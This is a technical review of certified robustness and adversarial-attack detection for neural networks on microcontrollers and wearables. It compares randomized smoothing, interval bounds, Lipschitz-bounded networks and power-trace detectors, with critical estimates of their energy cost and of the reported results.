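Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem in ordinary floating-point smoothing. When a computer adds noise to a number, the last few bits of the result can reveal the original number. They built a classifier that checks these bits and smoothed it with 100,000 noisy copies. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. They extended the method to a classifier that reached 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos, although every photo had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a model to pass a robustness test. In normally trained networks,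 Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the flawed certificates and correct ones.

Their correction also suits integer hardware. It treats rounding as the model's first step, so the device classifies the window after Gaussian noise is added and the result is rounded to whole steps. Cohen's proof holds for any model, including one that begins by rounding, so it applies without approximation. The device can draw the rounded noise directly by comparing random integers with a table of thresholds. Lin and colleagues had considered rounded Gaussian noise but rejected it because the rounding error seemed too hard to account for.

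Drawing this noise raised the time per CIFAR-10 photo from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds. Voráček and Hein avoid the delay by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every photo. A wristband could do the same with 1,000 stored noise patterns, which would fill 150 KB of flash at 150 one-byte values each. Reusing noise is fine for a developer's test set but risky on a device, because an attacker who extracts the stored patterns can look for an input for which they produce the wrong vote, and the confidence level doesn't apply to inputs chosen that way.

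### Lower precision makes each pass smaller

ARQ, Yang and colleagues' method, reduces the computation in each pass by varying the precision across layers. A reinforcement-learning program proposes a bit width for every layer, briefly retrains the network, estimates its average certified radius and uses the result to improve the next proposal. For ResNet-50, this search took about 72 hours, all before deployment.

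| Network on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | Bit operations | Size | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, float | 4,244 billion | 97.3 MB | 69.4% | 0.488 |
| ResNet-50, ARQ | 63 billion | 14.0 MB | 70.8% | 0.472 |
| MobileNetV2, float | 308 billion | 13.2 MB | 67.0% | 0.457 |
| MobileNetV2, ARQ | 4.6 billion | 2.2 MB | 62.0% | 0.385 |

The compressed ResNet-50 kept nearly all of its certified radius with 1.5% of the bit operations. MobileNetV2, which is closer to what a small camera would run, lost 16% of its radius and 5 points of accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to limited retraining.

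The 1.5% figure is for bit operations, and a wristband's energy use would not necessarily fall that far. The count multiplies the bit widths of the two numbers in each operation, so going from 32 to 4 bits reduces it from 1,024 to 16, or 1.6% of the original. Compared with an 8-bit model, the count falls only to a quarter, and many microcontrollers have no fast 4-bit multiplication. Even if energy per pass fell to a quarter, 100 passes would use 13% of the wristband's battery a day and 1,000 would use 130%. Yang and colleagues certified their final networks with a million copies per photo.

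### Smoothing designed for time series

Averaging several networks makes votes under noise more consistent, which increases the certified radius. Dong and colleagues get a similar effect from one network. They train it with random parts of the signal set to zero. They then choose five fixed masks, each of which blanks out a different set of readings, apply them to every noisy copy, and average the five outputs. On the ChlorineConcentration dataset, training took 275 seconds, compared with 1,338 for five separate networks.

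The saving does not include computation on the device. Five masks and 1,000 noise draws require 5,000 passes per window, which would take the wristband 50 seconds and use 26 batteries' worth of energy a day. The method does reduce storage, often the main obstacle on a microcontroller, because the device holds one network instead of five.

With InceptionTime at σ = 0.4, self-ensembling raised the average radius from 0.243 to 0.532 on ChlorineConcentration and from 0.814 to 0.862 on CricketX. This comparison overstates the benefit of self-ensembling, because the single network ran 1,000 passes and the ensemble ran 5,000. Giving a single network 5,000 passes would raise its largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.99σ. The masks often lowered accuracy on networks that process readings in sequence, in one case from 69.3% to 64.6%.

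ℓ2 distance measures time shifts poorly, even when the certified radius is large. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first certificate for dynamic time warping distance, which aligns two signals before comparing them. The certificate applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The smoothed detector takes the median score over 1,000 noisy copies of a window. This gives an ℓ2 radius r, which a formula converts into a warping radius.

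The conversion first finds how far each reading could move while staying within the range of its neighbors up to w steps away. Warping can produce movements like these without adding to the warping distance. Let E be the combined ℓ2 size of these movements and M the largest one. If r is greater than E, the published formula for the warping radius is √(M² + r² − E²) − M. Otherwise, the radius is zero.

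This formula appears to give too large a radius. It assumes that an attacker puts all the movement beyond the free range on one reading, but spreading it out is more effective. For example, if two readings can each move by 1 for free and r = 2, the formula gives a warping radius of 0.73. Moving both readings by 1.41 also produces an ℓ2 change of 2, yet each exceeds its free range by only 0.41, a combined distance of 0.59. The safe value, r − E, is also 0.59 here. Liu and colleagues report average radii from 0.011 to 0.351 at σ = 0.5, which are probably too large. A few of their maximum radii, up to 2.35, also exceed 1.23, the largest ℓ2 radius that 1,000 copies can certify at that noise level.

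The condition that r exceed E is hard to meet when the signal changes quickly. For the 2 Hz walking wave and the paper's setting of w = 4, E is about 1.8 g over 50 readings. With 1,000 passes, raising r to that level would take noise of at least 0.73 g per reading, more than twice the wave's amplitude. Allowing a stretch of only one reading, or 20 ms, lowers E to 0.40 g and the required noise to 0.16 g.

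The warping certificate also adds no protection beyond the ℓ2 certificate, because it works by showing that every permitted warp lies inside the ℓ2 radius. Under a warping attack, the new detector still scored much better than one with standard smoothing, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false alarms) of 0.948 against 0.761 on one dataset. Calculating a certificate does not change a detector's output, so this gain probably comes from the median and an added denoising step. Liu and colleagues list classification as future work and sampling time as a limitation.

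### Can newer methods manage with fewer passes?

*RRISE* (2026) describes two kinds of methods from 2024 that vary the number of passes by input. One stops sampling once the radius estimate is stable, and the other gives easy inputs fewer copies than ambiguous ones. Both can lower the average number of passes, which reduces battery use. Neither can certify a radius with fewer passes than a unanimous vote would need, because that limit applies to any method that only counts votes. For a radius of σ at α = 0.001, the minimum is 40 passes, even on the easiest window.

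*RRISE* trains a second model to estimate the radius without sampling. This model could fit on a wristband, but an estimate that is sometimes too high does not prove robustness, so the device would need some other guarantee that the estimate does not exceed the true radius.

With the usual formula, the classifier abstains whenever the top class gets less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a formula using the top two classes can still certify a radius from the same votes. If the true shares were 45% for walking and 20% for climbing stairs, the radius would be 0.36σ. This could help an activity recognizer with many classes but not a fall detector with two.

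Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports tighter estimates from small samples. Certified accuracy improves by at most 1.2% up to a radius of 2.0, and rises from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. From 3.0 to 4.5, the standard method certifies nothing, while Liang's certifies 53.8% of photos at every radius tested. That result is hard to believe, because a fixed number of votes limits the radius that can be certified, and the standard method already comes close to that limit.

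Continuous certification is more realistic on a phone than on a wristband. At 1.95 ms per pass, LITEWAY-Light could run 100 copies of each window in about 0.2 seconds. Running 1,000 copies would take just under 2 seconds and keep the processor busy 78% of the time. A wristband would have to certify only selected windows or use a certificate that needs no sampling.

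## Can a small model be certified without repeated sampling?

A device can certify its answer in one to three forward passes if the developer has trained the network for it. The device uses the network's weights to calculate how far an alteration within the budget could move the scores, so it doesn't need to classify noisy copies. Doing this for every window would use 0.5% to 1.6% of the imaginary wristband's battery a day. However, networks that are easy to certify classify unaltered inputs less accurately, and on photos the loss is large.

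### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, study a method that replaces each reading with the range of values an attacker could give it. It then works out the range of every value in the network, layer by layer:

1. Take the input as the center μ, and the ℓ∞ budget ε as the radius r of every reading.
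2. At a layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new center Wμ + b and the new radius |W|r, where |W| is the weights without their minus signs.
3. Subtract and add the radius to get the lower and upper ends of each range, and apply the layer's activation function to both. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.
4. Repeat for each layer. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no alteration within the budget can change the answer.

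Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1), zero bias and input (0.5, 0.2), and an attacker can change each reading by up to ε = 0.1. The output range has center 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The attacker can reach the upper end by raising the first reading to 0.6 and lowering the second to 0.1.

The radius can differ between readings, which suits sensor data. A developer could allow 0.03 g on the accelerometer and two degrees per second on the gyroscope.

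The range is exact for one neuron but loosens with depth, because the method doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose the network has two copies of this neuron and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. These errors build up across layers. A neuron with 64 inputs and weights of ±1/8 has a radius eight times that of its inputs, so three such layers can multiply the radius by 512. In an ordinary network, the final ranges usually overlap, so the method can't certify the prediction.

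Gowal and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network on its own bounds. By the end of training, half of the loss comes from ordinary scores and half from worst-case scores, which use the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for the others. The allowed perturbation starts at zero and grows slowly, because training fails otherwise. On CIFAR-10 photos with perturbations of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, interval bounds certified 31.6% of test images for a network trained this way, and a solver given up to ten minutes per image certified 32.0%. At 2/255, interval bounds certified 44.1% and the solver certified 50.0%.

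Checking an input takes about two forward passes, one for the centers and one for the radii. Ordinary classification takes a third, because the centers stop matching the ordinary values after the first ReLU. Three passes per window would use 1.6% of the wristband's battery a day. The device can often skip the ordinary pass, since a successful check identifies the winning class. The check needs roughly twice the working memory for intermediate values, but no extra flash for weights.

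### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network's Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast its scores can change. If an alteration has an ℓ2 size of d, the list of scores moves by at most L × d. In the worst case, the top score falls and the runner-up rises by L × d/√2 each, which closes the gap between them by √2 × L × d. The certified radius is therefore

R = (top score − second score) / (√2 × L).

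With a gap of 0.9 and L = 1, the radius is 0.64. To compute it, the device needs only its usual forward pass, a subtraction and a multiplication by a stored constant. For an input of 150 readings, this radius covers a change of up to 0.05 in every reading, in the units the network receives.

Almost any standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but a useful one is hard to find after training. The easy estimate is the product of the layers' constants. Seven layers with a constant of 3 each give 2,187, so a score gap of 0.9 certifies a radius of only 0.0003. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build layers whose constant is at most 1, for instance by dividing a weight matrix by the most it can stretch an input. Training must also push the scores apart, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. In the tutorial's example of one CIFAR-10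 photo, an ordinary network has a score gap of 10.2, but its answer changes at a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same photo.

The choice of layer affects how fast the model runs on a small device. Many designs let the developer compute the constrained weights once and store them, so inference takes no longer than in an ordinary network. Other designs need a Fourier transform in every layer or repeat part of the calculation for each input. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, so the method does not work for activity recognizers that use them.

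A certificate also depends on a sound calculation of L. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified radius too large. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found flaws in earlier certifiers and built one with a machine-checked proof. However, their proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real devices round the results of their calculations.

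Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can make certificates false. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, a search at the usual budgets found no image that broke a certificate. Murray then added large offsets, which cancel in exact arithmetic, to a hidden layer. The networks stayed accurate, but up to 7.9% of the certified images had false certificates. Murray's corrected method subtracts a limit on the rounding error from the gap. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, this lowered certified accuracy from 36.0% to 27.5% on CIFAR-10 and by at most 1.2 points on four other image tasks. Certification took 2 to 16 ms per input on a laptop processor. The method could not certify any inputs with 16-bit floating-point numbers.

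This is a problem for microcontrollers, because 8-bit rounding is even coarser. Interval bounds work better here because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The device can round both ends of a range just as it rounds an ordinary value, and the certificate then applies to the 8-bit network itself.

### Certifying before shipping or on the device

As with randomized smoothing, a developer can certify the test windows on a workstation before shipping. Unlike with smoothing, the result covers the single pass that the device runs, so the device does no extra computation and the developer can use a slow, precise solver. Certifying the test windows still doesn't show whether a particular new window is protected.

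That requires the device to compute a certificate itself. The last column of the table assumes a certifiable network that uses as much energy per pass as LITEWAY-Light.

| Approach | Passes per window | Wristband, battery per day | LITEWAY-Light, battery per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy computed before shipping | 1 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Lipschitz certificate on the device | 1 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
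| Interval bounds on the device | 3 | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 votes | 100 | 52% | 218% |

The device certifies the window it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker's budget is 0.2 and the received window has a certified radius of at least 0.2, the original window lies within that radius, so the network would have given it the same answer. An attacker can still try to make certification fail. With a Lipschitz certificate, an alteration of size 0.2 lowers the radius by at most 0.2, so an original window with a radius of 0.64 would keep at least 0.44. To be sure of passing the check under attack, an original window needs a radius of at least twice the budget, which is 0.4 here.

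*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) offers a compromise for networks that the developer cannot rebuild. A substitute function that needs little compute predicts whether randomized smoothing would certify an input, with a statistical limit on how often the prediction is wrong. Certification then takes one forward pass and keeps much of smoothing's certified performance at small radii. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs and not for each one. Such guarantees usually assume that new inputs resemble those used to set the limit, and an attacker has an incentive to choose inputs that don't.

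### What certified accuracy do small networks reach?

*VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2024) was an early attempt to fit certified networks into a fixed number of weights. It starts with a large untrained network and activates a random part of it. It trains on worst-case bounds, which lets inactive parts come back into use, and every few epochs it switches off the filters and neurons with the smallest weights. At the end it removes the inactive parts completely, so the network actually uses less memory and runs faster. The table gives results with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

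| Dataset | Starting network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer, uncompressed | 215,000 | 54.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer | 85,000 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer, uncompressed | 17.2 million | 66.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer | 1.6 million | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| SVHN | 4-layer, uncompressed | 215,000 | 60.0% | 41.4% |
| SVHN | 4-layer | 65,000 | 54.9% | 37.5% |
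| SVHN | 7-layer, uncompressed | 17.2 million | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | 7-layer | 2.2 million | 66.9% | 47.7% |

On an accelerometer with a range of 4 g, a budget of 2/255 would be 0.031 g, about the size of the attack in the walking example. The smallest networks would fit in a microcontroller's flash memory, and they lost little certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With about an eighth of the weights, the uncompressed 4-layer network did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as the compressed 7-layer one. A designer may therefore gain little by starting with a large network and cutting it down.

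These networks were pruned but not quantized. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) covers both pruning and quantization. In every training step, its method, CACTUS, computes the ordinary and worst-case losses for the full network and for a compressed version, and lowers their average. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS searches for the most harmful small change to the weights and trains against it. The comparison method, SABR, also trains for certification but ignores compression. Both methods used a 7-layer network.

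| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean, float | Certified, float | Clean, 8-bit | Certified, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | SABR | 99.2% | 98.2% | 93.5% | 56.1% |
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | CACTUS | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | SABR | 98.8% | 93.4% | 88.3% | 15.2% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | CACTUS | 98.1% | 92.9% | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 68.3% | 17.9% |
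| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CACTUS | 75.8% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% | 35.1% | 42.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CACTUS | 51.3% | 32.7% | 49.4% | 28.8% |

SABR's collapse is a strong reason not to certify a float network and then ship an 8-bit one, but the size of the collapse may be exaggerated. SABR's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 10 points at 8 bits, whereas the image models discussed earlier lost less than one. Even 16-bit floating point, which normally changes very little, cut it from 79.2% to 67.2% at the smaller budget. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, SABR kept 41.2% certified accuracy and CACTUS reached 44.8%. An older method that builds 8-bit rounding into interval bounds scored 56.9% on the 7-layer network at 2/255, close to CACTUS. Accounting for rounding during training seems to matter more than which of these two methods a developer picks.

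Xu and Singh used a verifier that Murray lists among tools that assume exact arithmetic, so their 8-bit certificates probably do not cover rounding inside the network as it runs.

CACTUS also handled moderate pruning well. With 70% of the network removed in whole filters and neurons, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 61.6%, compared with 54.9% for SABR. But a 7-layer network of this design has about 17 million weights, so it needs far heavier pruning to fit in 1 MB of flash. Removing 99% leaves about 170,000 weights, and certified accuracy fell to 18.5%. The 85,000-weight network from *VeriCompress* reached 41.0% at the same perturbation budget. This comparison puts CACTUS at a disadvantage because its training used at most 75% pruning, but the result again favors training a small network from the start.

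Certified training greatly reduces clean accuracy on photos. At 8/255, SABR's float network classified 52.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network described earlier. On handwritten digits, the loss is about one percentage point. The loss on motion data could be anywhere between the two, and a certificate would not justify using a fall detector that misses many more real falls.

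### Decision stumps for hand-computed features

Many wearables classify a few computed features, such as each axis's mean and variance, instead of raw readings. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two values. An ensemble averages the outputs of many stumps and picks a class based on whether the average is above one half.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to these ensembles without sampling. Because each stump depends on one feature and the noise on each feature is independent, the method can group the stumps by feature, calculate the probability of each group's possible outputs, and combine the groups one at a time. This gives the exact probability p that the ensemble picks its answer under noise, which goes into the usual formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For a single stump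 with a threshold of 0.3, a feature value of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, p is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and the radius is 0.2, exactly the distance to the threshold. Since p is exact rather than estimated from samples, the certificate has no failure probability and its radius isn't limited by a sample count.

| Two-class task | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
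| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 79.9% | 71.4% | – |
| Photos of shoes | 0.4 | 91.0% | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 63.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 23.0% |

Certifying one image took about 0.65 ms on server hardware. For 20 features with five stumps each, the calculation needs roughly 600,000 multiply-and-add operations and a 40 KB table. At ten clock cycles per operation, it would take about 45 ms on the nRF5340 and use 3% of the wristband's battery a day. A coarser table would reduce both the time and the battery use.

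The certificate covers changes to the features, but an attacker who uses sound or radio waves changes the sensor readings. An ℓ2 change of r across 50 readings moves their average by at most r/√50, but the effect on their variance depends on the signal, so the developer has to work out a safe limit for each feature. The method fits a two-class fall detector well, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, such as a typical random forest.

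### Has anyone tested this on a microcontroller or a wearable?

None of these studies measured a certificate on a microcontroller or used data from a wearable. Kaur and colleagues ran their networks on a Pixel 6 phone, where compression cut the 7-layer network's classification time from 6.4 to 3.5 ms and its memory use from 68.8 to 13.7 MB. They did not time certification. The closest on-device test is in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which ran a smoothing-based certificate for CIFAR-10 photos on a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. Certified accuracy was similar on these two small computers, but both have far more memory than a wristband.

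Much of the newest work is moving toward larger models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to between one and two billion parameters and describes earlier designs with up to 32 million parameters as small. The energy estimates for a wristband are still fairly reliable, because interval bounds and Lipschitz certificates use the same kinds of operations as an ordinary forward pass. The accuracy of a certified motion classifier is much harder to predict, but a developer can measure it on a workstation before choosing any hardware.

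## When does detecting attacks suit a small device better than resisting them?

Detection suits a small device when false alarms do little harm and the device has something safe to do after an alarm. A detector leaves the model unchanged, so answers on unflagged windows are as accurate as before, and some detectors need less computation than one forward pass. The main difficulty is that a wristband classifying 34,560 windows a day will raise false alarms regularly even if the rate per window is low. The detectors small enough for a microcontroller have also had only weak tests against attackers who try to fool both the detector and the model.

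### What a detector can read

A detector looks for a difference between clean and attacked inputs. Where it looks determines how much computation it adds and how much access to the model it needs.

| What the detector reads | How it works | Access to the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | A small separate network judges the raw readings | None | One run of the small network |
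| Answers to changed copies | The device filters or masks the input and checks whether the answer changes | Inputs and outputs | One forward pass per copy |
| Activations, the values inside the network's layers | The device compares them with typical values for clean inputs | Full | From a short calculation to many passes |
| Physical traces | The device records power use, radio emissions or processor events during a pass | Outputs, at most | A recording and a comparison |

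Mukta and colleagues suggest checking whether filtering the input changes the model's answer. This takes two passes per window, or 1% of the imaginary wristband's battery a day. Activation detectors vary more in how much computation they need. Some only calculate a distance, while others run the model repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measure how much the answers vary.

Paul and Zuzak (2026) point out in *AdvScan* that a company licensing a model as a sealed program can't read its activations or retrain it. This rules out adversarial training, so detection may be the company's only option. A wristband maker that trains its own model can choose either detection or adversarial training.

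### Detecting attacks from power use

The power a processor draws depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Adversarial examples tend to produce unusual activations, so they may also leave an unusual pattern in the power supply. AdvScan, Paul and Zuzak's detector, looks for that pattern. The developer prepares it separately for each class:

1. Put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and record the voltage across it while the model's last layer processes about 100 clean inputs of the class.
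2. Filter each recording to keep a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the processor's activity shows up most clearly.
3. Pick one recording at random as the template.
4. Calculate how closely each of the other recordings correlates with the template, and store the average m and standard deviation s of these correlations.

On the device, AdvScan makes one recording per input and calculates its correlation c with the template for the class that the model predicted. It then computes

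t = (c − m) / s

and converts t into a p-value, the probability that a clean input would be at least this far from the average. A p-value below 10⁻⁵ sets off the alarm. With 100 stored correlations, that threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations.

Suppose the correlations between clean "sitting" windows and their template are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A window with a correlation of 0.94 is one standard deviation below the mean and passes. A window with a correlation of 0.90 is five standard deviations below, which should happen to fewer than one clean window in a million, so the device raises an alarm.

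Using the predicted class makes the attacker's job harder. If an attack turns "fall" into "sitting", the detector compares the recording with those of people who really were sitting. Paul and Zuzak chose the last layer because it separated clean inputs from attacked ones most clearly in their tests, while early layers hardly separated them.

AdvScan was tested against FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks on two microcontrollers, one with a Cortex-M4 processor and one with a Cortex-M33. The nRF5340 in the earlier measurements also uses a Cortex-M33.

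| Task | Inputs per chip | Missed attacks, Cortex-M4 | Missed attacks, Cortex-M33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Spoken keywords | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

Across both chips, the detector missed 40 attacks in 318,400 inputs and raised no false alarms. These are strong results for a detector that runs on a microcontroller and is prepared without any examples of attacks.

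The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the total suggests, because most of the inputs were attacks. Paul and Zuzak don't state how many were clean, but their totals fit 100 per class on each chip, or about 6,400 altogether. With no alarms in 6,400 clean inputs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.05% at 95% confidence, or 16 a day on the wristband.

The threshold of 10⁻⁵ gives a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 only if the correlations follow a bell curve out to 4.7 standard deviations. Paul and Zuzak checked the curve's shape for each photo class with 100 correlations, but 100 values rarely reach even three standard deviations, so the check provides very little evidence about such rare events. Correlations also can't follow a bell curve exactly, because they can't exceed 1. Confirming the rate directly would take about 300,000 clean inputs without an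 alarm. One wristband would collect that many windows in nine days, so a manufacturer could run the test cheaply.

The model's ordinary mistakes may also set off the alarm. If it mistakes walking for climbing stairs, the recording may not match the stair-climbing template, even though nobody has attacked the device. The published results don't separate such mistakes from other clean inputs. Activity recognizers often make these mistakes, so a developer would have to measure how the detector responds to them.

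### How much time and energy does AdvScan add?

Inference alone takes the microcontroller 0.96 ms. When it also records and analyzes its own power use to detect attacks, the total rises to 2.6 ms, so detection adds about 1.64 ms. On the imaginary wristband, that would be a sixth of the time a forward pass takes and would use about 0.1% of the battery a day.

The 0.96 ms can't be the inference time for every model in the study. ResNet-20, the photo classifier, needs about 41 million multiply-add operations per image, but at its top speed the Cortex-M4 chip completes only about 70,000 clock cycles in 0.96 ms. The figure is probably for a much smaller model or only part of one. Using it as the baseline makes AdvScan look slower relative to inference than it would be in practice, because the time AdvScan adds depends mainly on the length of the recording.

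Each recording has 5,000 samples and takes up 10 KB. Storing one template of that length for each of the 18 activities in the earlier smartwatch dataset would take 180 KB of flash, almost a fifth of the nRF5340's total.

A separate chip can do the analysis, but the wristband has to send it the recording over a wire. Paul and Zuzak calculated that this would take a total of 12.6 ms over a fast link (SPI), 228 ms over a medium one (I²C) and 871 ms over a slow one (UART), all within a 2.5-second window. However, if the wristband's processor had to stay awake during the transfer, the slow link would use 45% of the battery a day, compared with 0.5% for the fast one.

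The on-chip version may also be less accurate. The microcontrollers' own converters take about 5 million samples a second, so they can only represent frequencies up to about 2.6 MHz. A 26.25 MHz signal would either disappear or show up at a false lower frequency, as the vibration did in the earlier accelerometer example. The external converter avoids this problem by taking 105 million samples a second. Paul and Zuzak don't report accuracy separately for the two arrangements, so the 2.6 ms and the 40 misses may not describe the same setup.

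Power patterns depend on the hardware and the model, so the developer has to repeat the preparation after changing either. Aging and hardware faults can also cause alarms, and Paul and Zuzak recommend recalibrating periodically. Preparing every wristband individually would lengthen production, and the study doesn't test whether templates from one unit work on another of the same type.

### Was the adaptive test strong enough?

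Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. This attacker starts with a large alteration and shrinks it until the alarm stops, then checks whether the model still gives the wrong answer. In all 500 runs, the alteration was too small to fool the model by the time the alarm stopped.

This rules out only a simple strategy. The attacker changed the size of the alteration but did not try to make the power use look normal. A stronger attacker would search for an alteration that produces the wrong answer and brings the last layer's activations close to those of genuine inputs in the wrong class. Someone who has extracted the model can calculate those activations without measuring any power. Until someone tests that attack, the 40 misses show only how well AdvScan catches attackers who do not take it into account.

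AdvScan may also miss the pulse-imitating attack described earlier, because a good enough imitation would produce normal activations and power use.

### Screening inputs before sending them

An older design, *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023), used detection to save radio energy on devices that collect images and send them to a server for classification. Its detector runs on the device and blocks images that look attacked. The detector is a three-layer network with about 6,000 weights, which take up 12 KB.

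Training pushes the average size of each layer's outputs toward a low value for clean images and a high value for attacked ones. After the first layer, the device accepts the image if the average is clearly low, blocks it if the average is clearly high, and otherwise runs the next layer. Stopping early reduced detection energy by 66%.

In simulations of a specialized chip, the detector used one twenty-fifth of the energy of an earlier design. Sending a small CIFAR image over Wi-Fi takes 6.8 mJ, so blocking 10,000 attacked images saves about 70 joules. Moitra and colleagues report that the whole system became more than 166 times as energy-efficient. That figure can't include the energy for sending clean images, because their test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and blocking every attacked one could at most halve the total.

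Screening saves energy only if attacks are common. On a Raspberry Pi 4, checking an image takes an estimated 0.4 to 1.9 mJ and sending one takes 6.7 mJ, based on the reported voltage, current and running times. Between 6% and 28% of images would have to be attacks before the energy saved by not sending them matched the energy used to check every image. A real device would rarely be attacked that often, so the better reason to screen inputs is to protect the classifier.

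False alarms would also be a problem on a wearable. With the detector in place, the share of clean CIFAR-100 images that reached the server and were classified correctly fell from 62% to 59%, which means the detector blocked about 5% of the images that the server would have classified correctly. At that rate, the wristband would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day.

Detection quality varied with the attack. Moitra and colleagues measured it with AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored above 0.95 on most gradient attacks but only 0.7 to 0.8 on C&W and AutoAttack. It also scored about 0.97 on images with plain random noise, which suggests that a noisy sensor could trigger false alarms. The 12-bit and 16-bit versions worked well, but 8-bit and smaller versions detected attacks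 poorly, which is a drawback for microcontrollers that run 8-bit models.

### Proving that a check took place

A clinic that relies on a patient's wearable may want to know that the device checked its inputs. The device could send its internal measurements, but these might reveal private information. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove the result of a check without revealing the measurement behind it.

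VERA uses hardware performance counters, which count processor events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. Attacks can change these counts by changing the activations. The device first makes a cryptographic commitment to its reading, which hides the number but prevents the device from changing it later. It then produces a zero-knowledge range proof, which shows that the hidden number lies within the normal range. If that range were 40,000 to 60,000 and the reading were 52,300, the clinic would learn only that the reading was in range.

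Chatterjee and colleagues tested VERA on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos. Verification took milliseconds, and a device can spread the work of producing proofs over a batch of inputs. The proof doesn't make the detector more accurate, so an attack that leaves the counter in its normal range would still pass. The counter itself also needs some protection, because malicious firmware could commit to a false reading and the range proof wouldn't reveal it. Simple microcontrollers often have only a few counters, so VERA suits phone-class devices better.

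### A detector with a guarantee

Many earlier detectors failed against adaptive attacks, and a proof avoids this problem for the attacks it covers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, provide one for patch attacks that stay within a small square of a photo. Their detector, HiCert, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of masks such that any patch of the allowed size lies completely under at least one of them.
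2. Classify the photo and a copy of it with each mask applied.
3. Raise an alarm if any masked copy gets a different answer from the whole photo, or gets the same answer with a confidence below a threshold τ.

The mask that covers the patch removes everything the attacker changed, so that masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean photo, and the attacker can't influence the model's prediction on it. A correct prediction sets off the alarm because it differs from the wrong prediction on the attacked photo. A wrong prediction with confidence below τ sets off the alarm whether or not it matches. HiCert can therefore certify any clean photo if each of its masked copies is either classified correctly or misclassified with confidence below τ.

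The guarantee is that every successful patch attack on a certified photo will trigger an alarm, though the clean photo may trigger one too. The table shows the results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the photo, using a model with 82.5% clean accuracy.

| Check | Certified accuracy | Correctly classified clean photos that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers only | 69.3% | 16.0% |
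| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
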